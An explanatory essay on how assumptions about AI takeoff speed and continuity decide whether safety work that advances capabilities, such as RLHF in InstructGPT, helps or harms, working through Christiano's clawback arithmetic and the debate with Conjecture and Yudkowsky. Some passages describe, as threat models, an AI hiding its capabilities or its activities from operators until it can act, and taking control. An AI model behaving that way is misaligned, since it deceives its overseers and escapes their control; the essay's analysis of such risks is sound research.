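# How assumptions about takeoff speed decide whether safety work that advances AI capabilities helps or harms

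## Takeoff speed, continuity and safety work that also advances AI

Research meant to make artificial intelligence safer often also makes it more useful. People who worry about dangerous AI disagree about whether that is good. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they expect AI to develop gradually, with time to learn from each generation of systems, or in a sudden jump.

A well-known case is InstructGPT, from March 2022. OpenAI's Alignment team, whose job was to get the company's models to do what people want, started from GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluently but needed careful prompting to follow an instruction. Contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs, and the team then trained the model towards outputs that people would rank higher, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with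 human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that the InstructGPT models made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should stay within a supplied text (21% against 41%). They also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked for respect. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

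One informed reader calls this progress because the team fixed part of a real failure and learned something about steering models while they were still weak enough for mistakes to do little damage. Another accepts the same results but calls the work harmful, because a model that people enjoy using brings in money that funds stronger models, and the field reaches dangerous AI sooner with its harder safety problems still unsolved.

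### Safety work with a side effect

Work to reduce the risks of AI can be called capability-adjacent safety work when it also makes AI systems more capable, more useful or more heavily funded. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this side effect a "capabilities externality". In their example, a researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure with or without raising its general abilities. If both rise, the safety score alone is not enough to tell whether the world has become safer, because a more intelligent model avoids some accidents but can also do more damage.

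Hendrycks and Mazeika focus on general abilities, such as accuracy and reasoning. A broader definition is more useful for the dispute about takeoff, one that counts as a capability externality any unintended speed-up of AI progress that safety work causes, including through customers and investors. For example, InstructGPT's training at first made the model worse on several public language benchmarks, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax" and greatly reduced by adjusting the method. Someone who looked only at those benchmarks would miss the large externality that shows up in what users preferred.

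Pure capabilities work, by contrast, aims at stronger AI, even when it happens to improve safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data, makes models more robust as well as more accurate. It still isn't safety research. Other work improves safety with little or no effect on capabilities. Their example is anomaly detection, where a system flags inputs that look unlike anything in its training data. Researchers can improve it without making the underlying model much better at its ordinary task. A single goal, such as making a model more truthful, can involve both capabilities and safety. A more truthful model may simply have more accurate beliefs, which is capability, or it may report its beliefs honestly and with the right degree of confidence, which Hendrycks and Mazeika count as safety.

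In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often progress in safety is mixed with progress in capabilities. They combined 26 chat models' results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning, into a single capability score for each model. They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on various safety benchmarks. The rank correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, which grades conversations in a way meant to match human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two "alignment" tests gauge capability about as well as capability tests do.

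That result supports the worry about externalities less than it might seem to. It shows that stronger models do better on tests of human preference, but a correlation across finished models can't show whether training for human preference makes a model stronger.

In a more recent case the mixture is part of the training objective. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-5. Earlier models had learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on whether the request looked malicious. Under the new method, graders score each response for safety, *s*, and for helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is the product:

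*r* = *h* × *s*

A seriously dangerous answer has a safety score of *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of *h* = 0.1 gets a reward of only 0.1, so training pushes the model to find something useful that it can safely say, such as a polite refusal that suggests a safe alternative. OpenAI compared two models that differed only in this part of their training. The new method gave safer answers to requests that could serve good or bad ends, about equally safe answers to openly malicious requests, and more helpful answers overall. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but the comparison was well controlled. This work would be hard to split into a safety part and a commercial part.

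### Takeoff, and how to tell a slow one from a fast one

Whether it matters that safety work also advances AI depends a good deal on what happens when AI becomes very powerful. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes it more loosely as the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. It also cites the lengths that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his book *Superintelligence*: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one.

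Much of the later debate uses a different definition, proposed by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked on InstructGPT. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast otherwise. The four-year interval must be complete because any year in which output doubles also falls within a four-year period in which output doubles, so without this condition every takeoff would count as slow.

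World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which means it grows just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Suppose growth runs at 10%, 20%, 25% and 30% in four successive years and then hits 100%. Output has multiplied by 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 1.3, or about 2.1, before the year of doubling begins, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. If growth stays at 3% for four years and then hits 100%, takeoff is fast. The word "slow" offers little comfort, because a five-year takeoff can pass this test, and Bostrom would have called that moderate.

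The test matters because of what people could do in the meantime. Alexander explains that if takeoff is slow, it will become obvious that something enormous is under way before the situation turns desperate, and people will have time to try out systems slightly below human level and involve governments. If takeoff is fast, researchers must have safety methods ready beforehand, without having tested them on anything close to the systems they are meant for.

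Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, objects that world output is a poor measure of takeoff speed. He argues that people should care about the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI. Output grows well after new capabilities appear, because designing products, building factories and overcoming incumbents may take years. An AI that can win a political struggle or quietly neutralise its opponents may bring about the point of no return much sooner. Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output only began to climb steeply around 1850.

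So the test can come out "fast" even though AI improved gradually and everyone saw it coming. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, profitable weaker systems have already alarmed the public and there have been plenty of small accidents to learn from, but the economy absorbs the technology so late that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. The test can also err in the other direction. A human-level AI that costs $10,000 an hour to run might be clever enough to take control but far too expensive to transform the economy, and output could then double slowly after the AI had already taken control.

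Alexander's essay sets out related complaints from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of fast takeoff. One is that a capability can exist without producing economic growth, as when regulators keep a working self-driving car off the roads for years. Another is that an AI trying to avoid attention may hide how capable it is.

Even without any lag, Christiano's test can classify smooth AI growth as a fast takeoff. Suppose everything other than AI produces 100 units a year, while AI output starts at 0.03 units and grows tenfold each year. Total output is then 100.03, 100.3, 103, 130 and 400 units in successive years. The economy more than triples in the last year, after growing by less than a third over all the years before it, so the test counts this as a fast takeoff even though AI output grew at a constant rate. If AI output grew about threefold a year instead, and the rest of the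 economy grew a little, the test would count the takeoff as slow.

One response is to measure AI's capabilities instead of economic output. A report by Tom Davidson for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy defines takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This measure avoids the delays caused by regulation and factory-building, but it is harder to check. National accounts already track output, while nobody publishes an annual figure for the share of tasks that AI could readily automate. Christiano's test remains the reference point partly because both sides can imagine checking it, though a "fast" result may reflect slow adoption rather than a sudden change in the technology.

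### Timelines, speed and continuity

Writers on AI risk often conflate timelines, takeoff speed and continuity, which can vary separately. A timeline is the time until AI reaches a stated level. Takeoff speed refers to how long takeoff lasts once it begins. Continuity refers to the size of the steps. Progress is continuous if each system is only a little better than its predecessor, and discontinuous if some system is far better than what came before.

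AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) measures such a leap in years. It extends the past trend and calculates how many years of progress at the old rate would have closed the gap between that trend and the new system. If a score has risen by two points a year and one new system adds twenty points at once, the discontinuity is ten years. The result depends on which measure is used and how the trend is extended, and AI Impacts acknowledges using judgement to extend it.

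Timelines are independent of takeoff speed. One person can expect human-level AI within five years and a takeoff that lasts several more, while another can expect no human-level AI for forty years and then a takeoff that lasts a week.

Speed and continuity are harder to keep apart, partly because the standard text, Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018), joins them. It contrasts continuous acceleration with a breakthrough within a small group, which it labels "fast takeoff". But a continuous process can be very quick. Scott Alexander compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly lower than the one a millimetre away but the descent is still terrifying. He was describing Davidson's forecast, in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs to 100% in only about three years, with no sudden leap. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats "continuous, but fast" as a separate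 category and includes world economic history in it, because output over the last ten thousand years fits a single accelerating curve, even though the industrial revolution still looks like an explosion on the scale of millennia.

The distinction between takeoff speed, continuity and timelines matters for the two readers of the InstructGPT result. If progress is continuous, what a safety team learns from today's model has a fair chance of applying to the next one, though whether it will be continuous is disputed. If takeoff is also fast, the team may have only months to use the lesson. Capability-adjacent work may also shorten timelines, and the harm from that depends on whether an early speed-up leaves less time later or more.

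The last term, overhang, means an unused reserve of computing hardware, better algorithms or untapped abilities in an existing model that could raise capabilities quickly once someone draws on it. Alexander compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. A large stock of idle chips might cause a similar jump in AI capabilities, although "compute overhang" now has several meanings.

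Most of the argument over capability-adjacent safety work concerns five practices:

- Iterative deployment, in which companies release successively stronger systems so that developers and society learn from each one.
- RLHF and related methods, which train models towards what human raters prefer.
- Safety research on frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given time, by organisations that often build those models themselves.
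- Measuring what AI systems can do and publishing the results, where rival developers and investors can read them too.
- Using up spare computing power early, so that less of it is lying around for a sudden jump later.

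## When a speed-up helps and when it harms: the calculation

If a safety team's work moves AI forward by a year, the time left to prepare for dangerous systems may shrink by less than a year. Christiano argued in 2023 that some of the lost time comes back later as slower progress. He was commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), in which the AI safety company Conjecture called it "obviously bad" to speed up public progress towards AGI, at least for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 10%.

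Christiano's reason is that much of what drives AI progress takes time, regardless of new discoveries. Companies raise their spending in stages and need time to build products, chips improve over years, and new researchers have to train. An early advance makes AI look better and speeds these up, but by less than the advance itself. AI is then ahead of them, and progress slows while they catch up. He thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the dangerous stage forward by only half a year.

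### The formula and its break-even points

The argument needs three numbers. The clawback fraction, *c*, is the share of the lost time that returns later. The late-time value, *v*, is how much a year close to dangerous AI is worth for safety, compared with a year now. The direct safety benefit, *b*, is what the work itself does for safety, in the same unit, so *b* = 0.25 means that the work is worth three months of ordinary preparation. A piece of work that advances AI by one year then has a net value of

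*b* + *cv* − 1

The 1 is the early year that people lose. In exchange they get *c* years later on, each worth *v*.

In Christiano's example, *c* is 0.5 and *v* is 2. With no direct benefit, the net value is 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. If ten years remain, nine ordinary ones and a final one with systems close to dangerous, the preparation people can do is worth 9 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 11. The speed-up leaves eight ordinary years and a year and a half near the end, worth 8 × 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 11. Dangerous AI arrives six months sooner, but the world is just as well prepared for it.

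A speed-up with no direct benefit breaks even when *v* = 1/*c*. With a direct benefit the condition is *v* = (1 − *b*)/*c*, which is easier to meet.

| Clawback fraction *c* | Time lost overall, per year of speed-up | Break-even *v* if *b* = 0 | Break-even *v* if *b* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 years | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 years | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 years | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 year | none | none |

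If none of the lost time is regained later, the value of late time doesn't matter, and the safety work has to be worth a full year of preparation by itself.

Christiano returned to the subject later in 2023 while discussing language-model agents (systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps). He again guessed 0.5 for *c* but said he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9, which covers every row of the table. For technical research, he guessed that *v* was 2, and much more in many cases, because researchers near the end can study real failures in systems that resemble the dangerous ones. He expected a steeper rise for policy. He thought a day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. Two more would make *v* = 4, and a speed-up would then break even if only a quarter of the time came back.

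Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks by contrast that alignment work has to go step by step, while many people can push capabilities forward in parallel. If so, many new researchers in the last year can't make up for a year lost early, and *v* is lower than their number suggests. Christiano disagreed and complained that Soares had given no real evidence, though Christiano had almost none himself. Nobody can measure *v* until the late period arrives, so both are arguing from their picture of how research works.

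### Where takeoff comes in

A slow, continuous takeoff gives researchers and governments some years with systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. An extra six months at that stage is worth a lot, so *v* is high. Lessons from today's models also carry over to later ones, which raises *b*. With *c* = 0.5, *v* = 3 and *b* = 0.1, the net value is +0.6.

A discontinuous takeoff has no such period. Progress may still slow down after an early advance, so *c* need not be zero, but the returned time comes before the jump, when AI looks much as it does now. Researchers can learn little from the systems available then about the one that comes after the jump, and nobody knows how close the jump is, so *v* falls towards 1. The direct benefit, *b*, shrinks too, because methods that work on weak systems may fail on the system that follows the jump. With *v* = 1 and *b* = 0, the net value is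 *c* − 1, which is negative unless all the lost time is returned. Two people who agree about what a project achieved, and even about *c*, can therefore disagree about whether it helped if they expect different kinds of takeoff.

Progress that is continuous but fast is harder to judge. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* suggests that once AI can fully automate AI research, software progress (better algorithms, data, prompting and everything else apart from computing power) might speed up roughly tenfold, and that this could happen just as extremely dangerous new capabilities appear. The speed-up might not happen, because good ideas may get harder to find, developers have to retrain each new model from scratch, and experiments use a lot of computing power. The presentation judges none of these obstacles decisive.

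If the last stretch in Christiano's break-even case goes ten times as fast, the progress that would have filled the returned half-year takes 18 days, so *c* drops from 0.5 to 0.05. If AI also does the safety research ten times as fast, each late year is worth ten times as much, so *v* rises to 20 and *cv* is still 1. Christiano notes in a footnote that AI labour makes late time more valuable but also harder to get back, and that the two effects cancel.

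They cancel only for work that AI can do. Legislatures and the public won't move ten times as fast just because software does. For preparation that runs at human speed, *v* stays at 2 while *c* is 0.05, and the speed-up loses nine-tenths of a year. Whether a speed-up helps before a fast, continuous takeoff therefore depends on how much of the necessary work AI can do, and someone can be confident that progress is continuous without knowing how much that is.

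### Progress that takes extra time instead of giving it back

In another footnote, which limits the whole argument, Christiano wrote that *c* must average zero across all forms of AI progress. If everything that drives AI moved forward by a day, dangerous AI would arrive exactly one day sooner, with no time regained later. So if some kinds of progress give back time, others must bring dangerous AI closer by more than they seem to.

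He expected *c* to be positive where investment is low, because money and people can flood in later and produce the same easy improvements anyway. That is much less likely where investment is already high. He guessed that *c* is above zero for all software progress and for spending on machine learning itself, and well below zero for more or better computing hardware.

A negative *c* means an advance that makes AI look a day better brings dangerous AI closer by more than a day. This makes some sense for hardware, because chip factories take years to build and a field short of chips can't quickly overcome the shortage by spending more. Extra hardware now removes a limit that everyone would otherwise have run into later.

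The effect could be large. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* includes a guess that software has accounted for about half of AI progress over the last five years. If the other half is hardware, and *c* is 0.5 for software, then *c* must be −0.5 for hardware for the average to be zero. With *v* = 2, a year's advance through software has a net value of 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, while a year's advance through hardware has a net value of −0.5 × 2 − 1 = −2.

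So a person who accepts Christiano's argument still has to ask what kind of progress a project causes. He was commenting on a dispute over RLHF, and he thought that holding it back was an especially poor way to slow AI down. RLHF is a fairly obvious idea that takes little time to put into practice, so if nobody had used it, somebody would have started soon after there was money in it. A new generation of chips could not be developed so quickly.

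### Why Christiano put the turning point at GPT-3

In 2023, even Christiano thought that faster progress had probably been bad since around GPT-3, in 2020, though he thought it had probably been good before then.

If someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, he guessed, AI might have reached its 2023 level in about 2018. GPT-3 would have arrived ten years early but the 2023 systems only five years early, so half of the head start would have disappeared, which matches *c* = 0.5. Further growth would have been slower because developers would already have found the easy improvements and been paying for big training runs. People would have had longer to respond, with systems worth studying available to them.

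Christiano later gave a similar example in which humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and a larger number of worse computers. Increasing spending much further would then have been prohibitively hard. AI would also have already been using a much bigger share of the world's computers, leaving fewer for a sudden expansion. He thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would plausibly have been several times slower in that world.

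The sign can change because *v* is the value of late time relative to present time, and present time has become more valuable. In 2012 hardly anyone was doing useful preparation, so losing a year mattered little. By 2023, in Christiano's view, society was putting much more effort into understanding and adapting to AI, while spending was already on course to grow alarmingly fast. As an invented example, suppose a year near the end is worth twice as much as 2023, and 2012 is worth a tenth as much as 2023. In 2012, *v* is then 20, and a speed-up with *c* = 0.5 brings a large gain. In 2023, *v* is 2, and the same speed-up brings no gain.

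By the same reasoning, the argument no longer holds once the late period begins. Time now is then late time, *v* is about 1, and a speed-up does harm unless its direct benefit covers the gap. Christiano wasn't sure when that would be. He thought it fairly likely that he would later decide faster progress in 2023 had been good after all, because really useful safety work only began with later systems. But he said faster progress could be significantly harmful if catastrophically risky AI was very close.

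Conjecture agreed that there had been a turning point but put it at GPT-2 instead. Its more basic objection was that early advances also affect what kind of AI people build. In its view, the field could have stayed with symbolic methods, or with many small models that each handle part of a problem, and either would have been safer than one large general model. GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew the field towards scaling up. The formula counts only time, so it leaves out this effect. If a speed-up commits the field to a more dangerous design, a few months of slower progress later would do little to offset the harm. Christiano thought the field's direction depended much less on chance, and if so, the calculation needs little adjustment for this effect.

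### Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

The simplest model of AI progress gives *c* = 0. Suppose capability *C* grows in proportion to its present level:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*

Capability then doubles at regular intervals. If a team raises *C* to the level it would otherwise have reached a year from now, growth continues from there, and every later milestone arrives exactly one year early. The same is true of any model in which the speed of progress depends only on current capability, even if growth keeps accelerating.

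For *c* to be positive, some other factor must also limit the pace of progress, and the advance must not speed that factor up enough to eliminate its lag. Christiano suggested investment, chips, trained people and products. How far these lag is an open question. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander's essay on Tom Davidson's forecast, describes two feedback loops that would shorten the lag and so push *c* towards zero: investors who see impressive demonstrations pay for bigger training runs, and AI tools speed up research directly.

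Conjecture went further and claimed that small steps of progress compound, so a slight push early on can bring catastrophe "significantly earlier". It illustrated this with two exponential curves, one of which got an early push and reached lethal AGI much sooner. If so, *c* would be negative for ordinary research as well.

Critics commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* pointed out that the push in the drawing wasn't small. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, worked out that it moved AI forward by a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe. Another commenter argued that if a jump brings AGI in ten years instead of fifteen, it amounts to five years of progress.

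Conjecture replied that the drawing was only meant to remind people of compounding, and gave an example. A discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion now, growing at 20% a year, leads to far more than $2 billion of extra investment after ten years (about $12.4 billion). Shah asked why anyone should measure the effect in dollars.

A worked case shows why his question is a good one. Suppose the whole field spends $20 billion a year and this spending also grows by 20% annually. The extra $2 billion puts spending 10% ahead, which is about six months of normal growth. Ten years later, the field would have been spending $124 billion without the extra money. The extra has grown sixfold to $12.4 billion, but it still puts spending only 10%, or about six months, ahead.

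Conjecture's worry is stronger if an advance makes investment grow faster, and doesn't just bring some of it forward. This could happen if, for instance, one startling product convinced several large companies that they were in a race. The lead in time would then grow. Conjecture hinted at something like this when it discussed chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. By Conjecture's account, a small circle of users knew the technique for a few years, and progress was drastically slower until it spread. Afterwards, models became more impressive and drew more attention and money.

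Christiano disputed nearly all of this. He thought that the trick caught on when models became good enough to benefit from it, that people inside the big laboratories had discussed it many times, and that the delay had almost no effect on when dangerous AI would arrive. If he is right, keeping an obvious idea quiet delays dangerous AI very little. Neither side had data on how much faster the field would have moved if everyone had used the trick from the start.

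In the same discussion, a commenter from AI Impacts shared preliminary, unpublished data on which of two crude models is closer to the truth. In the first, technology follows a trend that depends only on time, and a big advance is a lucky draw above the trend. Later progress falls back to the trend, so *c* would be close to 1. In the second, advances arrive at random and add up, so each one brings the goal closer by its full size and *c* is 0. AI Impacts looked at AI and other technologies and found that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards, which fits *c* = 0.

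This is weak evidence, as the commenter acknowledged. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, nobody had done rigorous statistics, and most of the trends were exponentials that hadn't begun to level off. The commenter's best guess was still that Christiano was right, and that advances come from a limited stock, so finding a big one now leaves fewer for later. The evidence also conflicts with Christiano's view less than it seems to, because he expects *c* to average zero over all kinds of progress, and a dataset that combines every kind of advance might well show that average. A proper test would separate neglected software ideas from the rest.

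Another participant gave three conditions that must hold for closing an overhang (using up the reserve of unused capability early) to be obviously good. First, people must be nearly certain that someone would close it eventually. Second, closing it early must not change what happens afterwards, so the demonstrations can't attract more investment and researchers can't get new ideas from having more time with the better systems. Third, closing the overhang must not be the only step left before AGI, because then closing it would bring AGI at once.

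The participant's ideal case was a button that makes half of the remaining research happen instantly, in a world where everyone knows that AGI is exactly *X* years away. After the button is pressed, no research happens for *X*/2 years, and then research resumes on its old course. AGI comes on the same date, so *c* = 1, and humanity spends half the remaining time with much more informative systems. Since no real project is like that, the participant concluded that the prudent choice is to leave overhangs alone.

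Shah objected that this amounts to rejecting anything with a downside, however large its benefits. The participant then claimed only that the harm from shorter timelines usually exceeds the benefit. Shah asked for an argument for that weaker claim. The strict conditions don't provide one, because they describe only when *c* is exactly 1, and a speed-up can be worthwhile at *c* = 0.5 if late time is valuable enough.

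### How large the side effect is

A harmful side effect may still be too small to worry about. Christiano thought that people arguing over capability externalities had skipped this question, and offered a rough estimate with three factors:

- *A* is the number of researchers working on existential safety, as a share of all AI researchers. He took 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
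- *B* is how much those researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore side effects, compared with what they would do by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- *C* is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, compared with the good of speeding up safety research by a month. He used 10.

A month of work by the safety researchers produces one month of safety progress, counted as 1 unit of benefit. It also advances capabilities by *A* × *B* months, and each month of that advance does *C* units of harm. The harm therefore offsets *A* × *B* × *C* of the work's value. With *B* = 0.1 and *C* = 10, that is 1% of the value if *A* is 1%, and 10% if *A* is 10%.

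*C* is as high as 10 because a speed-up leaves less time for everything people do to reduce the risk, including policy and general adaptation. Choosing 10 assumes that safety research is a tenth of the total. Christiano then noticed that he had treated capabilities research as the only thing that brings dangerous AI closer, when better chips, experience with products and the training of new people do so too. He put the share of research below 30%, which cuts the range to at most 0.3–3%, and his final figure was about 1%.

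Avoiding the side effect also sets back safety work. Christiano guessed that if safety researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, the loss would be at least two to four times as bad as doing 30% less work, because everyone would crowd into the remaining topics.

He thought the real disagreement was about *B*. He believed that many people in AI safety would put it nearer 100%, and that they seemed to think in terms of ten times as much for the most useful alignment work. With *C* held at 10, the estimate changes as follows.

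| *B* | Cost of the side effect if *A* = 1% | Cost of the side effect if *A* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% of the value of the safety work | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

A value of 10 seems extreme because it means that people trying to make AI safe advance it ten times as much as they would if that were their goal. This could be true of a few projects if safety researchers have unusually good ideas about where AI is going, but it is hard to believe as an average across thousands of people. The estimate is an average, though, and a single influential result could have a far larger effect than the typical paper. Christiano accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation.

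He also suspected that some critics were really objecting that the work didn't improve safety. Work that does nothing for safety isn't worth doing even if it has no side effects, and calling it a capability externality distracts from the main problem.

The estimate doesn't cover people who advance AI on purpose because they think it will help safety. Conjecture said this worried it most, and Christiano agreed that it matters much more than the side effects of ordinary safety research. For deliberate acceleration, *B* is around 1 by definition. A company that advances the frontier to study more capable models therefore can't argue that *B* is small, and its case depends on the values of *b*, *c* and *v*.

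### Deciding without knowing which takeoff is coming

Nobody knows whether takeoff will be slow or discontinuous, so the practical question is how likely the slow one has to be. Take *c* = 0.5 and *b* = 0 in both worlds, with *v* = 3 if takeoff is slow and *v* = 1 if it is discontinuous. A one-year speed-up is then worth +0.5 in the slow world and −0.5 in the discontinuous one. If *p* is the probability of the slow world, the expected value is

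0.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.5

The speed-up is worth it if the slow world is more likely than not.

Conjecture wouldn't want anyone to act on such a narrow margin. It argued that the case for acceleration should be overwhelming, because money and prestige make people likely to find reasons for advancing AI, and any one group can go ahead without asking the others. Shah thought Conjecture had misjudged the people it was addressing. In his experience, alignment researchers feel uneasy about adding to the danger and their friends admire safety work, so they could easily be biased against acceleration. Both claims are about who is likely to misjudge *c* and *v*, and a person could reasonably ask for a wider margin without agreeing with either.

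The 50% threshold also depends on the two worlds having equal stakes. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong used made-up odds to illustrate a case where the stakes are unequal. In one world, a fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard, and acceleration by companies cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%.

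If the two worlds are equally likely, acceleration raises the overall chance of survival from 3% to 25%. If *p* is the probability of the world where acceleration helps, it breaks even when 45*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/46, or about 2%. Someone could be 97% sure that acceleration is harmful and still favour it, because the chance of survival in the harmful world is already so low that acceleration can reduce it only slightly.

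Other invented odds give the opposite result. Suppose the slow world is already fairly safe, and acceleration raises the chance of survival there from 90% to 91%. Suppose also that careful preparation matters a lot in the discontinuous world, and acceleration cuts the chance of survival there from 20% to 10%. Acceleration then helps only if *p* is above about 91%. Yudkowsky's followers and critics tend to argue about how likely a discontinuous takeoff is, but the calculation also requires estimates of the chance of surviving one, with and without acceleration.

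## The dispute over whether progress will be continuous

Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. Kokotajlo has put it at 70%, and Yudkowsky thinks that several separate reasons would each be enough to rule out a slow one. If a speed-up is worth it whenever a slow takeoff is more likely than not, Christiano has a reason to favour it and the other two have a reason to oppose it. (These numbers mix up speed and continuity, because most of this debate treats a fast takeoff and a sudden jump as the same thing.)

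The argument goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. Hanson expected AI to change the world over decades or longer, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions had, with each invention making the next one possible. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had something like a human mind in a computer, extra computing power and the AI's own work would make it superintelligent within a few years at most, and perhaps within hours. Hanson thought the first such minds would be copies of human brains. Scott Alexander points out in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that this makes Hanson's version less relevant now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. In 2018, Christiano revived the case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds*, without relying on copied brains. He and Yudkowsky argued about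 it for several days in an online chat in September 2021.

### The slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues that before anyone can build a machine that does something very well, someone can build one that does it slightly worse and is usually worth nearly as much. Competition makes it likely that somebody will build and use this earlier machine. Suppose a company could raise enough money today to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months ago, half that sum would probably have paid for a weaker AI that could still transform the world, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. A government could reason the same way about a military advantage. Christiano therefore expects extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed drastically.

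Yudkowsky grants that there is always some precursor, but he denies that it has to matter. In his view, a precursor with 95% of a later system's technology may have less than a tenth of its effect. The year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and no company before Amazon had most of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

He also points to the nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on how many of those split another atom. Two piles of uranium whose parts look almost identical can therefore behave very differently. If 1,000 neutrons each lead on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, practically none are left after 10,000 generations. If each leads to 1.001, there are about 22 million.

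Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his rule, though he thinks even they were less abrupt than the jump Yudkowsky expects from AI. The Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He estimates that it would have taken a few more years and a few more tens of billions for the bomb to deliver significantly more destruction per dollar than ordinary weapons. An invention can come suddenly while its impact builds up over years. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, another of Yudkowsky's examples, had to get much better before it was important, and aviation grew into an industry as it improved.

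That seems right about aeroplanes and at least partly right about the bomb, but it doesn't answer another of Yudkowsky's examples. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious. Once it could hide everything, it might act. Its behaviour would then change suddenly, even though its ability to hide had improved smoothly. Competition between companies wouldn't make this change gradual, because the AI would still have something to lose by acting too soon.

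### Chimpanzees and humans

General intelligence has appeared once before, in humans, and it seems to have appeared abruptly. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees without much change in ability. It roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, and the result was language, mathematics and spaceships.

Alexander applies this to the timescale of AI research. Going from chimpanzee to human took about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. AI research began in 1955, so the same share of its history is about one year. A chimp-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so an AI that followed this timetable would produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Alexander admits the comparison is forced.

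Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or technology, so a simple change that would have made them far better engineers could go unused for millions of years. AI companies want useful systems from the start and will make any such change as soon as they find it. On this view, the human case shows how fast an ability can improve when nobody has been working on it, but gives little evidence about abilities that thousands of engineers are already trying to improve.

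He also supposes a 50% chance, before looking at the evidence, that evolution's neglect of technical ability would produce a leap like this even if intelligence itself improves smoothly. The leap is then at least 50% likely if intelligence improves smoothly and at most 100% likely if it improves in jumps, so seeing the leap can at most double the odds that intelligence improves in jumps. Someone who began at 30% would go up to 46% at most.

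The limit depends on the one-in-two figure. Yudkowsky thinks explanations produced to excuse an awkward fact usually deserve a low probability, and if the figure is one in ten, the odds can rise tenfold. He also thinks the human case shows that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain was enough to make it general, whatever evolution was selecting for, because evolution adds only a few genes at a time. The same brain that learned to chip handaxes and outwit its neighbours could also learn nuclear engineering. If a change that small can have such broad effects, AI researchers might come across one too.

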